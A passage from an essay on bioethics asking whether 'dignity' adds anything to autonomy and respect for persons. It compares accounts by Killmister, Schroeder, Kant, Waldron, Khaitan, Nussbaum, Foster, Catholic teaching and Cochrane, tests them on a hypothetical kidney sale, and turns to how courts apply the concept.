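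If nurses who joke about an unconscious woman become rougher with patients who can feel, the hospital has a good reason to stop them. But most people who condemn the jokes aren't predicting how the nurses will treat other patients. If a careful study found that the joking relieved the nurses' stress and made them gentler with other patients, Pinker would have to withdraw his objection, but few other people would conclude that the woman had not been wronged.

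A critic could reply that this reaction is a habit formed in ordinary life, where relatives do find out and contempt does lead to neglect, and that the habit persists even when a philosopher rules those consequences out. The reply has some force, since hypothetical cases are an unreliable guide. But critics already accept that a person can be wronged without anyone noticing. Macklin's own list of principles includes confidentiality, and a doctor who reads a neighbour's medical file out of curiosity breaches it even if she tells no one and the neighbour is never upset or worse off. Undetected contempt might therefore wrong a patient too.

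Someone could also argue that the nurses' jokes are wrong because they degrade the nurses themselves. In *The particularity of dignity*, Pols, Pasveer and Willems (2017) asked five doctors and six nurses in the Netherlands to describe end-of-life cases where dignity was at stake. The professionals felt that their own dignity depended on that of the people they looked after, so giving up on one meant giving up on the other. This plausibly explains why good nurses find contempt for patients shameful, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Joking about a chair degrades nobody, so joking about the woman can degrade the nurses only if there is something about her that they ought to respect.

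### Neglect, ridicule and consent

People invoke dignity most readily in cases where it is least needed. Pols and colleagues recall the outrage in the Netherlands over "pajama days", when understaffed nursing homes left residents unwashed and in their nightclothes. In another Dutch case, an observer saw urine running down an elderly resident's ankles. People described both as violations of dignity. But a resident left in wet clothes is cold and sore, and the home has a duty to look after her, so an inspector could close the home without appealing to dignity.

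The same inspector would have more trouble with a case in which care workers dress a man with advanced dementia as a baby and film him for their friends. He is warm and clean, and he enjoys both the attention and the ice cream they give him. He cannot give valid consent to being filmed, but he cannot give valid consent to the ice cream either, and nobody thinks it wrong to let him have it. His lack of consent therefore does not explain why filming him is different. His welfare does not explain it either, since he enjoys both.

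Perhaps he would have been appalled in earlier years, and a defender of autonomy can appeal to that. No such appeal is possible if the same treatment is given to a woman with a severe intellectual disability from birth. Ryan discusses the abuse of cognitively disabled people who go along with it, and says that the abusers exploit a vulnerability that should have restrained them. The film differs from the ice cream in this respect, because the care workers use the man's inability to see what they are doing in order to make him ridiculous.

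Respecting a patient's choices may not be enough to protect their dignity. In a reply to Macklin, Miles Bore described a patient who understands and agrees to a procedure, benefits from it and has it kept confidential, yet still feels a loss of dignity. Dresser's chapter for the President's Council on Bioethics gives examples from hospitals, such as flimsy gowns, staff gossip, trolley rides through public corridors, and groups of students who come into the room to study the patient.

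Autonomy explains more of this than Bore allows. A woman who agrees to a bowel examination has not agreed to let other people watch, and her doctor should have asked her. Pinker reduces dignity to autonomy because, he says, respecting dignity means treating people as they wish. But patients also wish for better lunches and a room with a view, and a hospital that provides neither has not wronged them. Pinker cannot explain from patients' wishes alone why they have a claim not to be humiliated but no claim to a better lunch. He also needs some idea of what people may demand from one another.

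Dresser also describes doctors who ask too much of a patient's autonomy, for instance by telling her to decide whether her symptoms are bad enough to go to hospital. The patient gets a choice but feels abandoned. A critic can call this bad medical care, however, since the doctor has withheld the judgment she came for.

Some defenders go further and hold that a person's consent does not remove an indignity. Watt (2020), in *The Dignity of Human Life*, gives the example of people who volunteer their living, unconscious bodies for surrogacy or for training in amputation. Macklin's supporters could answer that a person may donate her body in this way if she understands what she is doing. Since the two sides disagree about whether such donation is wrong, the example cannot show that Macklin's supporters have missed anything. Baertschi offers examples that more people would accept. He argues that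 if respecting people's worth were the same as respecting their autonomy, neither voluntary slavery nor dire poverty would in itself infringe human dignity, a conclusion only some libertarians would endorse. Even these cases are not decisive. A defender of autonomy can oppose voluntary slavery because the person gives up all his later choices, and the harm of poverty is not hard to describe in terms of welfare or basic rights.

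### What patients mean by losing their dignity

Several researchers have asked patients about their own sense of dignity. In the best-known study, the Canadian psychiatrist Harvey Chochinov and colleagues asked 213 people with terminal cancer, 170 in hospital and 43 outpatients, to rate their sense of dignity once, on a scale from 0 (no loss) to 6 (extreme loss). *A systematic review of patient‐reported dignity and dignified care* (Fuseini, Ley and colleagues, 2022) reports that 54% had a strong sense of dignity, only 7.5% (16 people) reported a moderate loss or worse, and the rest reported a minimal or mild loss. Patients in hospital tended to report a greater loss than outpatients, and those who could do more for themselves tended to report a smaller one.

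The figures are evidence against the common assumption that dying of cancer generally destroys a person's sense of dignity. They are weaker evidence about whether dignity is redundant, because the patients were rating something that illness can take away, not inherent dignity. An essay in the magazine Dumbo Feather describes a cancer patient who has lost control of his bowels and feels unable to look others in the eye, however carefully they reassure him. He might well score 5 on Chochinov's scale, but nobody has wronged him. The unconscious woman whose nurses mock her could not answer the question. Patients' ratings also correlated with depression and quality of life, so a critic might say that the scale measures one part of welfare.

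In an English study from the review, researchers surveyed 3,611 hospital patients before staff received communication training and 2,082 afterwards, and the average dignity score rose. A nurse can introduce herself and explain what she is about to do without giving the patient any more choice, so the result suggests that patients care about more than getting to decide. In two Chinese studies from the review, 22% to 23% of patients had a moderate to severe loss of dignity. These studies used a different questionnaire from Chochinov's, so the gap between their results and his may be due to the questions as much as the hospitals.

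BioEdge's *'Human dignity' is not 'useless'* summarises a paper in the Journal of Medical Ethics in which the philosopher Linda Barclay explains what such patients are missing. Barclay agrees with Macklin that intrinsic dignity is a useless concept, but she thinks patients who complain of indignity have correctly noticed that others are treating them as social inferiors. On her account, people have dignity when those around them follow the social norms for treating one another as equals. She cites research that found that sick, homeless and poor people regularly face rudeness, condescension and contempt in everyday life. People who are regularly treated as inferiors are also easier to abuse, especially if they have a cognitive impairment. Barclay concludes that one can respect persons and their autonomy without treating them with dignity.

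Barclay's account fits the woman whose doctor discusses her bowels with ten students and never speaks to her. She signed the consent form, but he still behaves as though she ranked below everyone else in the room. The account applies less clearly when inequality is part of the job. A surgeon is dressed, upright and in charge while the patient is half naked on a table, and no hospital could avoid that. Barclay would need to specify which inequalities insult a patient and which are just part of being ill.

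If dignity is a status that others confer, then a patient whom everyone despises does not have it, and Barclay has to explain why he should. The obvious answer is that he is already their equal in worth, whatever they think of him, but that is very close to the intrinsic dignity she has just rejected. Without some such premise, her account describes what the patient lacks but does not show that anyone owes it to him.

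Entwistle, Cribb and Mitchell also describe disrespect in health care as a failure to relate to people as equals, and they find that this description covers small slights that might otherwise seem too minor to count. They add that a focus on autonomy and dignity sometimes obscures this failure. If they are right, a critic could drop "dignity" and object to inequality instead. The example of the doctor's ten students would then not count against the charge that dignity is redundant, provided the critic added equality to Macklin's list.

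### Fifteen years of replies

In *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated*, Hofmann found that some of those who replied to Macklin had misread her and attacked a claim she did not make. Others argued forcefully that dignity does things that respect for persons and autonomy do not. Macklin had asked why so many articles appeal to dignity as if it meant something more than respect for persons. Ann Gallagher, in a response that Dresser cites, answered that it does mean something more. Dresser called Macklin's verdict premature because bioethicists had made little effort to work out what dignity meant.

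Both replies are weak. Widespread use is a reason to look for a meaning, as Dresser says, but it doesn't guarantee a clear one, since people also talk confidently about luck and karma. Further work may clarify the concept of dignity, but expecting it to do so doesn't make the concept clear now.

Hofmann concludes that dignity is a generic concept that covers more ground than autonomy or respect for persons. On his account, it protects people in many ways and concerns how they relate to one another as well as what each may decide. He therefore thinks Macklin was wrong to say that medical ethics could eliminate it without losing any content. But a generic concept can cover more than any one of its parts without adding anything to all of them together. "Furniture" covers more than "chairs" or "tables", yet a removal firm with a complete inventory doesn't need the word. A hospital that had listed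 consent, confidentiality, non-discrimination, equality and freedom from abuse might likewise have no further use for "dignity".

The comparison fails if the list is incomplete. Hofmann also describes dignity as more "norm-formative" than its rivals, meaning that people use it to arrive at new rules. Before phones had cameras, no hospital had a rule against nurses sharing pictures of sleeping patients. The first people to object to this might have appealed to privacy, or might equally have said that the nurses were treating patients as entertainment. Someone who had only the old list would have to wait for a new item that covered the case. This is a practical reason to keep a general term, though it does not show that the term has to be "dignity".

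### Is respect for persons any clearer?

Respect for persons is clearer than dignity when it means only honouring people's choices, because a hospital, for example, can check whether a patient agreed to an operation. But in that sense it doesn't protect an infant, who has never chosen anything.

In its wider sense the principle also requires people to protect those who cannot choose, and here it becomes about as unclear as dignity. The Belmont Report and Joseph Fletcher already differed on who counts as a person. Commonweal's editorial reply to Pinker points out that supporters of legal abortion and people who regard abortion as homicide both say they are respecting persons. The principle also leaves open what the vulnerable need protection from. If they need protection only from injury and neglect, the nurses who wash the unconscious woman well and mock her have complied with it. If they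 also need protection from contempt, the principle forbids treating a human being as though she had no worth, which is what defenders of dignity wanted to forbid.

Ryan tries to join the two ideas using what Darwall calls recognition respect, a disposition to give a fact proper weight in deciding what to do. On this view, treating patients with dignity means weighing everything that matters morally about them, including their vulnerability and the people who love them, and acting accordingly. One objection is that anyone who reasons well about a patient does this anyway. Ryan replies that dignity also calls for reverence and keeps the focus on the individual. In the dispute over life support, reverence adds no reason beyond those about pain and benefit. It matters more on the ward where the nurses are joking, because their attitude is the only thing wrong with their care.

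Autonomy and welfare therefore leave only a small group of wrongs unexplained, namely contempt for people who cannot notice it and never had a view about it, and ridicule in which someone happily takes part because he cannot understand it. In these cases "dignity" and "respect for persons" in its wider sense express the same idea, so either term identifies what is wrong. Macklin could drop the word "dignity" without loss, as Baertschi concedes when he offers "intrinsic value" as a substitute, but she would still need the idea to explain what the nurses did wrong. A hospital that kept the idea, under either name, would still have to tell its staff which jokes and photographs count as contempt.

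## Can the content of dignity be stated precisely?

A hospital that forbids contempt for patients needs some account of the dignity that contempt denies. Macklin asked for criteria, and philosophers, lawyers and the Catholic Church have all offered them. Most of these accounts are exact enough to apply to a real patient, but they repeatedly run into trouble over who has dignity. Basing dignity on a particular feature excludes human beings who lack it, so an account that includes everyone has to explain why they all have dignity without relying on such a feature.

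### Four meanings and one capacity

In *Dignity: Two Riddles and Four Concepts*, the philosopher Doris Schroeder (2008) separates four meanings of dignity to answer two puzzles. The first is that campaigners for and against assisted dying both appeal to dignity. The second is that people who try to picture a dignified person think of Nelson Mandela, not of a rapist, although human rights declarations attribute the same dignity to both. Kantian dignity is an inviolable property of all human beings that gives each of them a right never to be treated simply as a means. Aristocratic dignity is the outward bearing of someone who acts as high rank requires. Comportment dignity is the bearing of someone who behaves as society expects, so a guest who tells a rude joke with his mouth full at an official dinner lacks it. Meritorious dignity is a virtue that combines courage, justice, temperance and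 wisdom with a sense of one's own worth.

These definitions solve the puzzle about Mandela. Both he and the rapist have Kantian dignity, but he also has meritorious dignity. The definitions help less with assisted dying. Schroeder thinks opponents mean Kantian dignity, which no illness can reduce, while campaigners mean comportment and merit, which pain and helplessness can destroy. One of her examples is Diane Pretty, who had motor neurone disease, campaigned in Britain for a right to assisted suicide, and died in 2002 in the way she had most feared. But campaigners can also appeal to Kantian dignity as a reason to respect Pretty's decision. Schroeder doubts that any one notion of dignity can easily resolve deep moral dilemmas.

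Only Schroeder's Kantian concept of dignity restricts what other people may do, but she leaves part of its scope unexplained. Kant attributed dignity to rational beings. Schroeder extends it to all human beings because constitutions and international law do so, and she sets aside what Kant's view implies for people with little or no capacity to reason. Most people want the wider scope. But the fact that a treaty covers infants doesn't explain what it is about them that others must respect.

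Suzy Killmister, also a philosopher, thinks that medical staff need one concept of dignity instead of four. In *Dignity: not such a useless concept*, Killmister (2010) drops aristocratic dignity as irrelevant to medicine and merges comportment and merit into "aspirational" dignity, which people have while they live by their own principles. She finds each of the two remaining concepts inadequate alone. If dignity is a worth that nobody can lose, it gives a nurse little guidance beyond providing the bare necessities. If it is living up to one's own standards, soiled sheets don't violate the dignity of a man who has never controlled his bowels, because he has no standard against them.

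Killmister joins the two by defining dignity as the inherent capacity to uphold one's principles, and by distinguishing a capacity from an ability. An injured athlete loses the ability to compete but keeps the capacity, since treatment could restore the ability. Similarly, a hospital that leaves a patient half naked on a trolley takes away her ability to live by her standards of modesty, but she keeps the capacity to do so, and her worth lies in that capacity. This also separates dignity from autonomy, because two patients may have the same say over a procedure while only the one whom the staff screen from public view keeps her self-respect.

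Killmister's account is definite enough to have awkward implications, which she accepts. It judges a patient's dignity by his own standards, so a racist patient who feels humiliated when a black doctor treats him does suffer a loss of dignity. She replies that equality, respect for persons and the doctor's own dignity outweigh his. Dignity in her sense is therefore one consideration among several, and it gives weaker protection than the overriding kind that lawyers usually claim for it. Relying on a patient's own standards can also leave some people with too little protection. A woman who has spent forty years in a bad institution may have stopped expecting clean sheets or a closed door, and the less she expects, the fewer ways her carers can violate her dignity.

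The account also leaves out people who have never been self-aware and never will be, because they have no capacity to uphold principles. Killmister considers extending the protection across a whole life, so that an adult's interest in avoiding humiliation also covers time spent in a coma or in infancy, but she has doubts about this and admits that it still would not cover everyone. For the rest, she points to other considerations, such as their susceptibility to pain, and to the dignity of the staff, who betray the principles of their profession if they abuse a patient. But a nurse who mocks a permanently unconscious infant betrays her principles only if they require her to respect the infant, and the account gives no reason why they should.

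Killmister argues that anyone who gives dignity content by naming a reason why human life has value risks excluding people who lack the relevant property. She suggests that staff assume every human being has the capacity, since they cannot reliably tell who does. A doctor can follow that rule, but it only guards against mistakes, so it gives no protection when everyone knows that a patient lacks the capacity. In later work, she goes further and treats human dignity as a status that people confer on one another instead of one they are born with (Killmister 2017).

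### Persons as ends

On the Kantian reading, which rests on the contrast between price and dignity, there are two separate prohibitions, one against treating a person as replaceable and one against merely using them. If a farmer's cow dies and the insurer buys him another, he has what he had before, but parents whose daughter dies in hospital do not recover their loss when the child in the next bed gets better. A supermarket may still replace a cashier without wronging her, because the first prohibition applies to her as a person, not to the job she does.

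Kant's account of dignity covers rational beings, wherever they are found, and that is its best-known difficulty. A paper on Kant for the President's Council on Bioethics acknowledges that his thought can seem too rigidly dualistic to give much guidance on matters such as stem cell research. If everything is either a person with dignity or a thing with a price, a five-day-old embryo and a man in the last stage of dementia must each be one or the other.

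Another difficulty concerns consent. Schroeder takes the rule against mere use to mean that nobody may instrumentalise people without their reasonable consent. On that interpretation, a man who understands what he is doing and sells a kidney suffers no indignity. But in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant called it a partial suicide to sell or give away a tooth for transplanting into another person's mouth. A Kantian who follows him to the letter must forbid a woman to donate a kidney to her sister, which hardly anyone wants. One who relies on consent ends up with something close to autonomy, as Macklin predicted. To forbid the sale and allow the gift, a Kantian needs a further premise, perhaps that payment puts a price on a person. But the buyer pays only for the kidney, so the Kantian would still have to show that putting a price on a body part puts a price on the whole person.

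### Equal rank, and acts that deny it

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron starts from the Roman and aristocratic meaning of dignity as rank, which most modern writers set aside. In his Tanner Lectures, Waldron (2009) observes that moral philosophers call dignity a status, but that status is a complicated legal idea. Kings, bishops and professors, for example, once each had a different dignity. He proposes that modern law has kept the high rank and given it to everybody.

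In 1606, for instance, officers in London arrested the Countess of Rutland over a debt, and the court of Star Chamber held the arrest unlawful because she was a peeress. Today nobody in England goes to prison merely for owing money to a shopkeeper. On Waldron's view, ordinary people have in this way acquired immunities that once belonged to the nobility. Dignity forbids treatment that people used to think beneath a noble, such as a flogging, or a trial at which the accused has no chance to speak. Dignity therefore has a common historical model after all, the high rank of the Roman office-holder, except that modern citizens have no one ranked beneath them.

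The usual objection to Waldron's account of dignity as a high rank is that a rank everyone holds is not a rank. Waldron can answer that it is high compared with how most people used to live, since guards, for example, may no longer beat prisoners. A more serious problem is that a court cannot tell from the idea of high rank which privileges to extend to everyone. Everyone can have a countess's protection from arrest for debt, but not her servants or her right to go through a door first. And since law confers the rank, the account needs some other reason why law ought to confer it on an unconscious infant, or not take it away from an unpopular minority.

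Tarunabh Khaitan, who teaches law at Oxford, argues in *Dignity as Expressive Norm* that whether an act disrespects someone's dignity depends on what the act expresses, not on its consequences. Roughly, the norm of dignity forbids acts that express a person's lesser worth. Suppose a clinic makes patients from one ethnic group use a side door, although the waiting room and the treatment are identical. Nobody's health suffers, but the rule expresses that these patients count for less. A tired nurse who forgets a patient's lunch does more harm, but the mistake doesn't express that the patient counts for less.

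This account fits the wrongs that autonomy and welfare explain badly. Care workers who film a man with dementia dressed as a baby express contempt, even though he enjoys it. But it is hard to decide what an act means. If the meaning is whatever the actor intends, a doctor who sincerely believes that women cannot follow medical explanations, and so speaks only to their husbands, may disrespect nobody. If it is whatever the other person takes it to be, a racist patient can accuse his doctor of insulting him just by being there. The best answer is probably what an informed and fair-minded observer would take the act to mean, but that depends on local custom, since calling an old man by his first name can be friendly on one ward and condescending on another.

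Differences in custom are a smaller problem for Khaitan's account than they seem, because a rule against insults can be the same everywhere even if different words are insulting in different places. But the account can't set its own scope. An act can express that someone has lesser worth only by comparison with the worth he really has, and that standard has to come from elsewhere. Khaitan claims only that a useful conception of dignity, distinct from equality and autonomy, may be possible, and that if there is one, it is likely to be expressive.

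### What a human being can do and become

Martha Nussbaum ties dignity to capabilities, meaning what a person is actually able to do and be. She lists ten that she considers central, including bodily health, bodily integrity, practical reason (the ability to form a plan for one's own life), friendship with others, and play. On her account, a state respects human dignity only if it brings everyone up to a minimum level in each, and it may not make up for too little of one with more of another. A government that feeds people well but jails its critics therefore does not respect its citizens' dignity. This duty to provide a minimum would explain why the Universal Declaration connects dignity with wages and social security.

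Nussbaum set out the view in an essay for the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Dignity and Bioethics*. She includes any child of human parents who has at least some of the basic capacities for human activity, so a severe intellectual disability does not exclude anyone. She excludes a patient in a permanent vegetative state and a child born without most of the brain. Her list has also been criticized as circular. She chooses its ten items by asking what a life worthy of human dignity requires, so the list cannot also define dignity. It is better read as a detailed interpretation of an idea that people already partly understand.

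Whether this account excludes people with dementia is disputed. Soofi's *What moral work can Nussbaum's account of human dignity do* examines four objections to talk of dignity in dementia care, including exclusion. A woman who no longer recognises her daughter cannot form a plan of life, and she may also lack some of Nussbaum's other capabilities. Soofi also worries that Nussbaum's list takes too narrow a view of a full life and offers carers little practical guidance.

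Nancy Jecker, a bioethicist who had recommended capabilities as a guide to dementia care in her book *Ending Midlife Bias*, replied that Soofi was drawing sweeping conclusions from narrow premises. Part of his case relied on Kantian dignity, which requires rational agency, whereas a capability account doesn't require it. Her method is to identify what threatens a particular patient's capabilities and address it. The woman may be unable to plan for next year, but she can choose between two cardigans and join in a song. A carer who dresses her in silence to save time takes away a capability she still has.

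Jecker's argument is the stronger one for most people with dementia, because most of them can still do a good deal. It is weaker at the very end, when a patient responds to nothing. Soofi also keeps Nussbaum's account, but he modifies it and combines it with a list of signs of well-being in people with dementia, drawn up by the psychologists Tom Kitwood and Kathleen Bredin, which includes humour, pleasure and relaxation. Formosa (2022) discusses this proposal in *Care for well-being or respect for dignity?*. The man whose carers film him in a baby's bonnet is relaxed and laughing, so he would score well on a measure of well-being even though his carers are wronging him.

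Charles Foster, an Oxford barrister and ethicist, builds his account of dignity around cases like this. In *Human dignity in bioethics and law*, a response to critics of his book, Foster (2015) describes youths in a casualty department who gaze lustfully at the uncovered body of a seriously brain-damaged girl, who enjoys their attention. He thinks that one can describe what is wrong only in the language of dignity, or in language that depends on it. The book identifies dignity with objective human flourishing, which means living well as a human being, whether or not the person notices or minds. The girl's enjoyment therefore doesn't settle whether the episode is wrong, and Foster also considers what it does to the others involved, including the youths.

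Foster's account condemns the youths even if the girl doesn't object, which autonomy cannot do. But flourishing comes in degrees. A healthy and much-loved surgeon flourishes more than a lonely patient with chronic pain, so if dignity is flourishing, the surgeon has more of it, and human beings are not equal in dignity. In another of Foster's examples, people play football with a dead man's head. The dead man can no longer flourish, so on his account the damage must be to the players or the bereaved. And if the right decision is the one that yields the most flourishing overall, a hospital might sacrifice one patient's flourishing to increase another's, which is the kind of exchange that dignity is supposed to rule out. The theologian Charles Camosy, one of Foster's critics, pressed him on whether anybody can ground dignity without theology.

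### The Catholic account

The Catholic Church grounds dignity in theology, though it maintains that reason alone can also recognise it. *Dignitas Infinita* (2024), a declaration from the Vatican's Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, concedes that "the dignity of the human person" is open to various interpretations and potential ambiguities. It therefore distinguishes four senses, much as Schroeder does. Ontological dignity belongs to a person simply because he or she exists and God has willed, created and loved that person. Moral dignity depends on how people use their freedom, so a murderer can lose it. Social dignity concerns living conditions, which extreme poverty can make undignified. Existential dignity depends on how people experience their own lives, so someone with every comfort may still lack it if they have no peace or hope.

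The argument rests on the first sense, whose scope is as clear as that of any account. The only condition is membership of the human species. The declaration rejects the phrase "personal dignity" because some people count as persons only those who can reason, which would exclude unborn children, dependent old people and people with mental disabilities. It also rejects the idea that people grant one another dignity. If they did, they could also withdraw it, which is a strong objection to Killmister's later view.

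To explain why species membership should matter, the declaration uses an old definition of a person as "an individual substance of a rational nature". This definition includes a sleeping man, an infant and a woman in a coma, who cannot reason at the moment, because each is an individual of a kind whose nature is rational. Having a rational nature is different from having a hidden ability to reason. An infant who will never be conscious has no latent capacity in Killmister's sense, but on the Catholic view the infant still has a rational nature, which illness has kept from developing.

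The content of ontological dignity is harder to state precisely. The declaration counts poverty, human trafficking, sexual abuse, violence against women, abortion, surrogacy and euthanasia among the violations of dignity. Many of these judgments need more than the premise that every human being has infinite worth. In its discussion of surrogacy, for instance, the declaration says that a child has a right to a "fully human (and not artificially induced) origin". Someone could agree that the child has infinite worth without seeing why this gives the child a claim to one method of conception over another. The additional premise comes from Catholic teaching about marriage and procreation. The declaration also calls war a denial of human dignity while reaffirming a right of self-defence, which leaves a soldier facing an invasion without clear guidance.

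The Church's teaching on execution has also changed. The declaration says the death penalty violates human dignity in all circumstances. Until 2018 the Catechism allowed it in rare cases, although the Church already taught that every human being, including criminals, has inalienable dignity. Catholics may be right that the change reflects a better understanding of the same principle, but the earlier understanding did not settle whether the state may execute a murderer.

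Pope Leo XIV (2026) uses the same four senses in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his May encyclical on artificial intelligence. He writes that moral, social and existential dignity can grow or shrink, but no sin, failure or humiliation can diminish ontological dignity. He calls dignity infinite because God's love for human beings is both infinite and unconditional. He considers the idea that people must earn or justify their worth particularly insidious, because it leads others to value them for their efficiency. This matters for AI because, if human worth doesn't depend on performance, it doesn't fall when a machine performs better.

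Leo also warns that if dignity has no foundation and people stop asking why rights are universal, those in power may one day deny rights that now seem untouchable, perhaps with the apparent consent of a frightened or manipulated public. The drafters of the Universal Declaration took the opposite approach, agreeing on a list of rights and leaving out the reasons. Leo's warning is plausible, but a foundation protects people only so far as those in power accept it, and a government that does not believe in God will want one that does not depend on religion. Following Francis, Leo answers that reason can discover values that derive from human nature, but the secular critics of dignity dispute this.

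### Cochrane's case for dropping the word

The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane reviewed the defences of dignity that followed Macklin's editorial and rejected all of them. In the abstract of *Undignified bioethics* (2010), he lists the three familiar complaints, that dignity is indeterminate, reactionary and redundant. He then examines what he considers the four most plausible conceptions of dignity: as virtuous behaviour, as inherent moral worth, as Kant understood it, and as the integrity of the human species. He grants that each is coherent but argues that each is fundamentally flawed, which is a different objection from vagueness and in some ways a more damaging one.

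First Things' *Pushing a Dangerous Anti Human Exceptionalism Undignified Bioethics* (2010), a hostile blog post, presents at length Cochrane's objection to inherent moral worth. Cochrane accepts that the idea is coherent and useful. It would forbid doctors to experiment on groups of people against their will, even if doing so might bring rapid progress. But he asks what gives every member of *Homo sapiens* this worth. Language, moral action, sociability, sentience and self-consciousness are the obvious candidates, but each is missing in some human beings. He concludes that it is arbitrary to stipulate that all and only humans have inherent worth, and that bioethicists should instead debate "moral status" and which characteristics confer it.

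The other three conceptions face similar objections. BioEdge's *Human dignity under fire again in leading bioethics journal*, another critical summary, attributes to Cochrane the assumptions that well-being is enough for a flourishing life and that having interests is enough for moral status. If the first is right, a person can live well without behaving in a dignified way, and virtuous behaviour loses its special importance. The second would make Kant's requirement of rationality too demanding, since an infant in pain has an interest in the pain stopping. Defenders of species integrity, the idea that medicine should not alter what is distinctively human, have to explain why such a change would be wrong if it left nobody worse off. A genetic change that protected children from malaria would alter the species slightly, and few people would object on that ground.

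BioEdge complains that Cochrane leaves rationality off his list of characteristics. Adding it would not help, because some humans never reason either. First Things gives a better reply, which resembles the Catholic argument. It holds that the characteristics belong to human nature even though infants have not yet developed them and illness or disability has stopped other people from expressing them.

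This has some merit. Never speaking is a misfortune for a child but not for a rabbit, so people do judge individuals partly by their kind. But that explains only why the child's condition is a misfortune. Cochrane, who works on animal rights, would still ask why a doctor has stronger duties to the child than to an animal with the same abilities. First Things adds that rejecting equal human worth would invite fetal farming and killing for organs. That is a reason to fear the loss of the belief in equal worth, and perhaps a good reason to keep it in public life, but it is not evidence that the belief is true.

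The philosopher Inmaculada de Melo-Martín answered Cochrane two years later in *An Undignified Bioethics* (2012). She argues that several of the flaws he finds come from his own readings of the four conceptions. She also argues that if flaws like these were grounds for discarding a concept, bioethicists would have to discard most of their ethical concepts, leaving a bioethics "without much ethics at all".

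Her second point also applies to Cochrane's own replacement, "moral status". Philosophers disagree about whether moral status depends on sentience, on having interests, on reason or on something else, and each proposal excludes somebody or includes too many. If it depends on having interests, a permanently unconscious woman may have none, in which case the nurses who joke over her body wrong no one. Cochrane could reply that "moral status" at least makes clear that there is a question, whereas "dignity" implies that it has been answered. That is a fair reason for philosophers to prefer his term in a seminar, but it doesn't show that his answer is any less disputed than theirs.

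### One kidney, several verdicts

In a hypothetical case, a healthy forty-year-old man with a steady job sells a kidney to a public agency for a fixed sum, which he will spend on his daughter's education. He knows the risks, nobody has pressured him, good surgeons perform the operation, and the agency gives the kidney to whoever needs it most. These details remove most worries about exploitation and unfair access. In the table, "inferred" marks a verdict that follows, more or less firmly, from an account whose defender is not quoted on organ sales.

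| Account | Who has dignity | Verdict on the sale | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder's Kantian concept | All human beings | Allows it, given reasonable consent | Inferred |
| Schroeder's other three concepts | People of a certain rank, bearing or virtue | No verdict | Inferred |
| Killmister (2010) | Anyone with the capacity to uphold principles | Depends on whether selling violates his own standards | Inferred |
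| Kant | Rational beings | Forbids it, and forbids free donation too | From his remark about the tooth |
| Waldron | Everyone, through equal high rank | Unclear | Inferred |
| Khaitan | Everyone whose worth an act can deny | Depends on what the sale expresses | Inferred |
| Nussbaum | Humans with at least some basic capacities | Probably allows it, if his health stays above the minimum | Inferred |
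| Foster | Anyone who can flourish | Depends on its effect on everyone involved | Inferred |
| Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith | Every human being | Forbids it | Condemns organ marketing; its application to a free seller is inferred |
| Cochrane | Drops dignity | Depends on the interests at stake | Inferred |

The Catholic verdict needs the last qualification because the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith condemns the marketing of organs in a passage about trafficking, alongside slave labour and terrorism, and the man in the example is not a victim of traffickers. But in the same declaration, the Dicastery says that surrogacy violates a woman's dignity even if she chooses it freely, because she becomes a means to other people's gain or desire. The same reasoning would apply to him.

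Waldron's account is unclear because high rank supports both answers. A nobleman could dispose of his property as he pleased, which suggests that the man may sell his kidney, but he would also have thought it beneath him to sell part of his body. Khaitan's answer would vary between countries. If only the poor sold kidneys and only the rich received them, the trade might well express the idea that some people exist to supply organs to others. A public agency that paid all sellers the same and allocated organs by need would weaken that message, and might even express gratitude.

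Several of the "depends" verdicts are definite. Under Killmister's account, a doctor has to find out whether the man regards the sale as degrading, and can do so by asking him. Applying Foster's account requires much more, because someone has to judge how the sale affects the flourishing of the seller, his daughter, the surgeon and the patient, and compare the results.

People who think the sale is permissible need not mention dignity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sale of Human Organs* sets out the view that people should be free to sell parts of their bodies unless there are strong reasons to the contrary. International bodies have opposed such sales. Andorno, a scholar of biomedical law, quotes the World Health Organization's 2010 guiding principles, under which people may donate organs only without payment and states should ban both buying and selling. An official can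 apply that rule without any theory of dignity, and it is more exact than every account in the table, but the accounts disagree about whether it is the right rule.

### Definite accounts and a disputed choice

Critics who call dignity empty are wrong about most of these accounts. A Kantian who has explained what counts as merely using someone has made a claim specific enough to be disputed and possibly wrong, and so has a bishop who says that surrogacy violates a child's dignity. Bagaric and Allan's complaint that dignity has no boundaries does not apply to Killmister, who draws a boundary and then worries about the people outside it.

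Their charge still holds against a bare appeal to dignity in a statute or a code of ethics, as it did in the dispute over the lethal drug. Suppose a father's will divides his estate "fairly" among four children. One wants equal shares, one wants shares according to need, one thinks the child who nursed him deserves most, and one wants to count the loans he made while he was alive. Each can calculate the result to the penny, but the will still does not settle who gets the house. Similarly, a law that forbids violations of dignity does not settle whether the man with the kidney may sell it, however exact the theories a judge might use to interpret it.

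The comparison also shows the limits of the complaint, since people with different theories can agree on a case. None of the four children thinks that a neighbour who has stolen the silver has a fair claim to it. Similarly, nearly every account in the table condemns a hospital that takes the man's kidney by force while he is under anaesthetic for something else. The hospital uses him without consent, overrides his standards, treats him in a way no peer would tolerate, expresses contempt for him and damages his health. Cochrane would also condemn it, by appeal to the man's interests, so a judge could decide the case without first choosing a theory.

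The accounts of dignity disagree most about the patients for whom the idea was most needed. A nurse who mocks an infant who will never be conscious denies the child's ontological dignity, and on Khaitan's account her act expresses the view that the child has less worth. On Killmister's 2010 account, she mainly betrays herself. Kant's account does not cover the child, Nussbaum's might not, and Foster would have to show that the child or somebody else flourishes less as a result. The Catholic account does protect the infant, but it relies on a claim about human nature that many people reject. Anyone who wants to give a reason for dignity and also guarantee that it includes every human being has to defend such a claim or find a reason that does not depend on what the individual can do.

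## What happened when courts had to apply dignity?

A judge may have to decide whether an unconscious infant has dignity, a question philosophers can leave open. Courts in many countries have had to say what dignity requires, and lawyers have recorded the results. These records are the nearest thing to an experiment on whether the concept works, though a rough one, because countries differ in much besides their use of the word and nobody can rerun a case without it.

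### What judges agree on

McCrudden compared how courts in Europe, North America, South Africa, Israel and elsewhere had used dignity up to 2008. He found that judges generally accept the minimum core idea of human worth that he had identified in the legal texts, but agree on little beyond it, sometimes even within one country.

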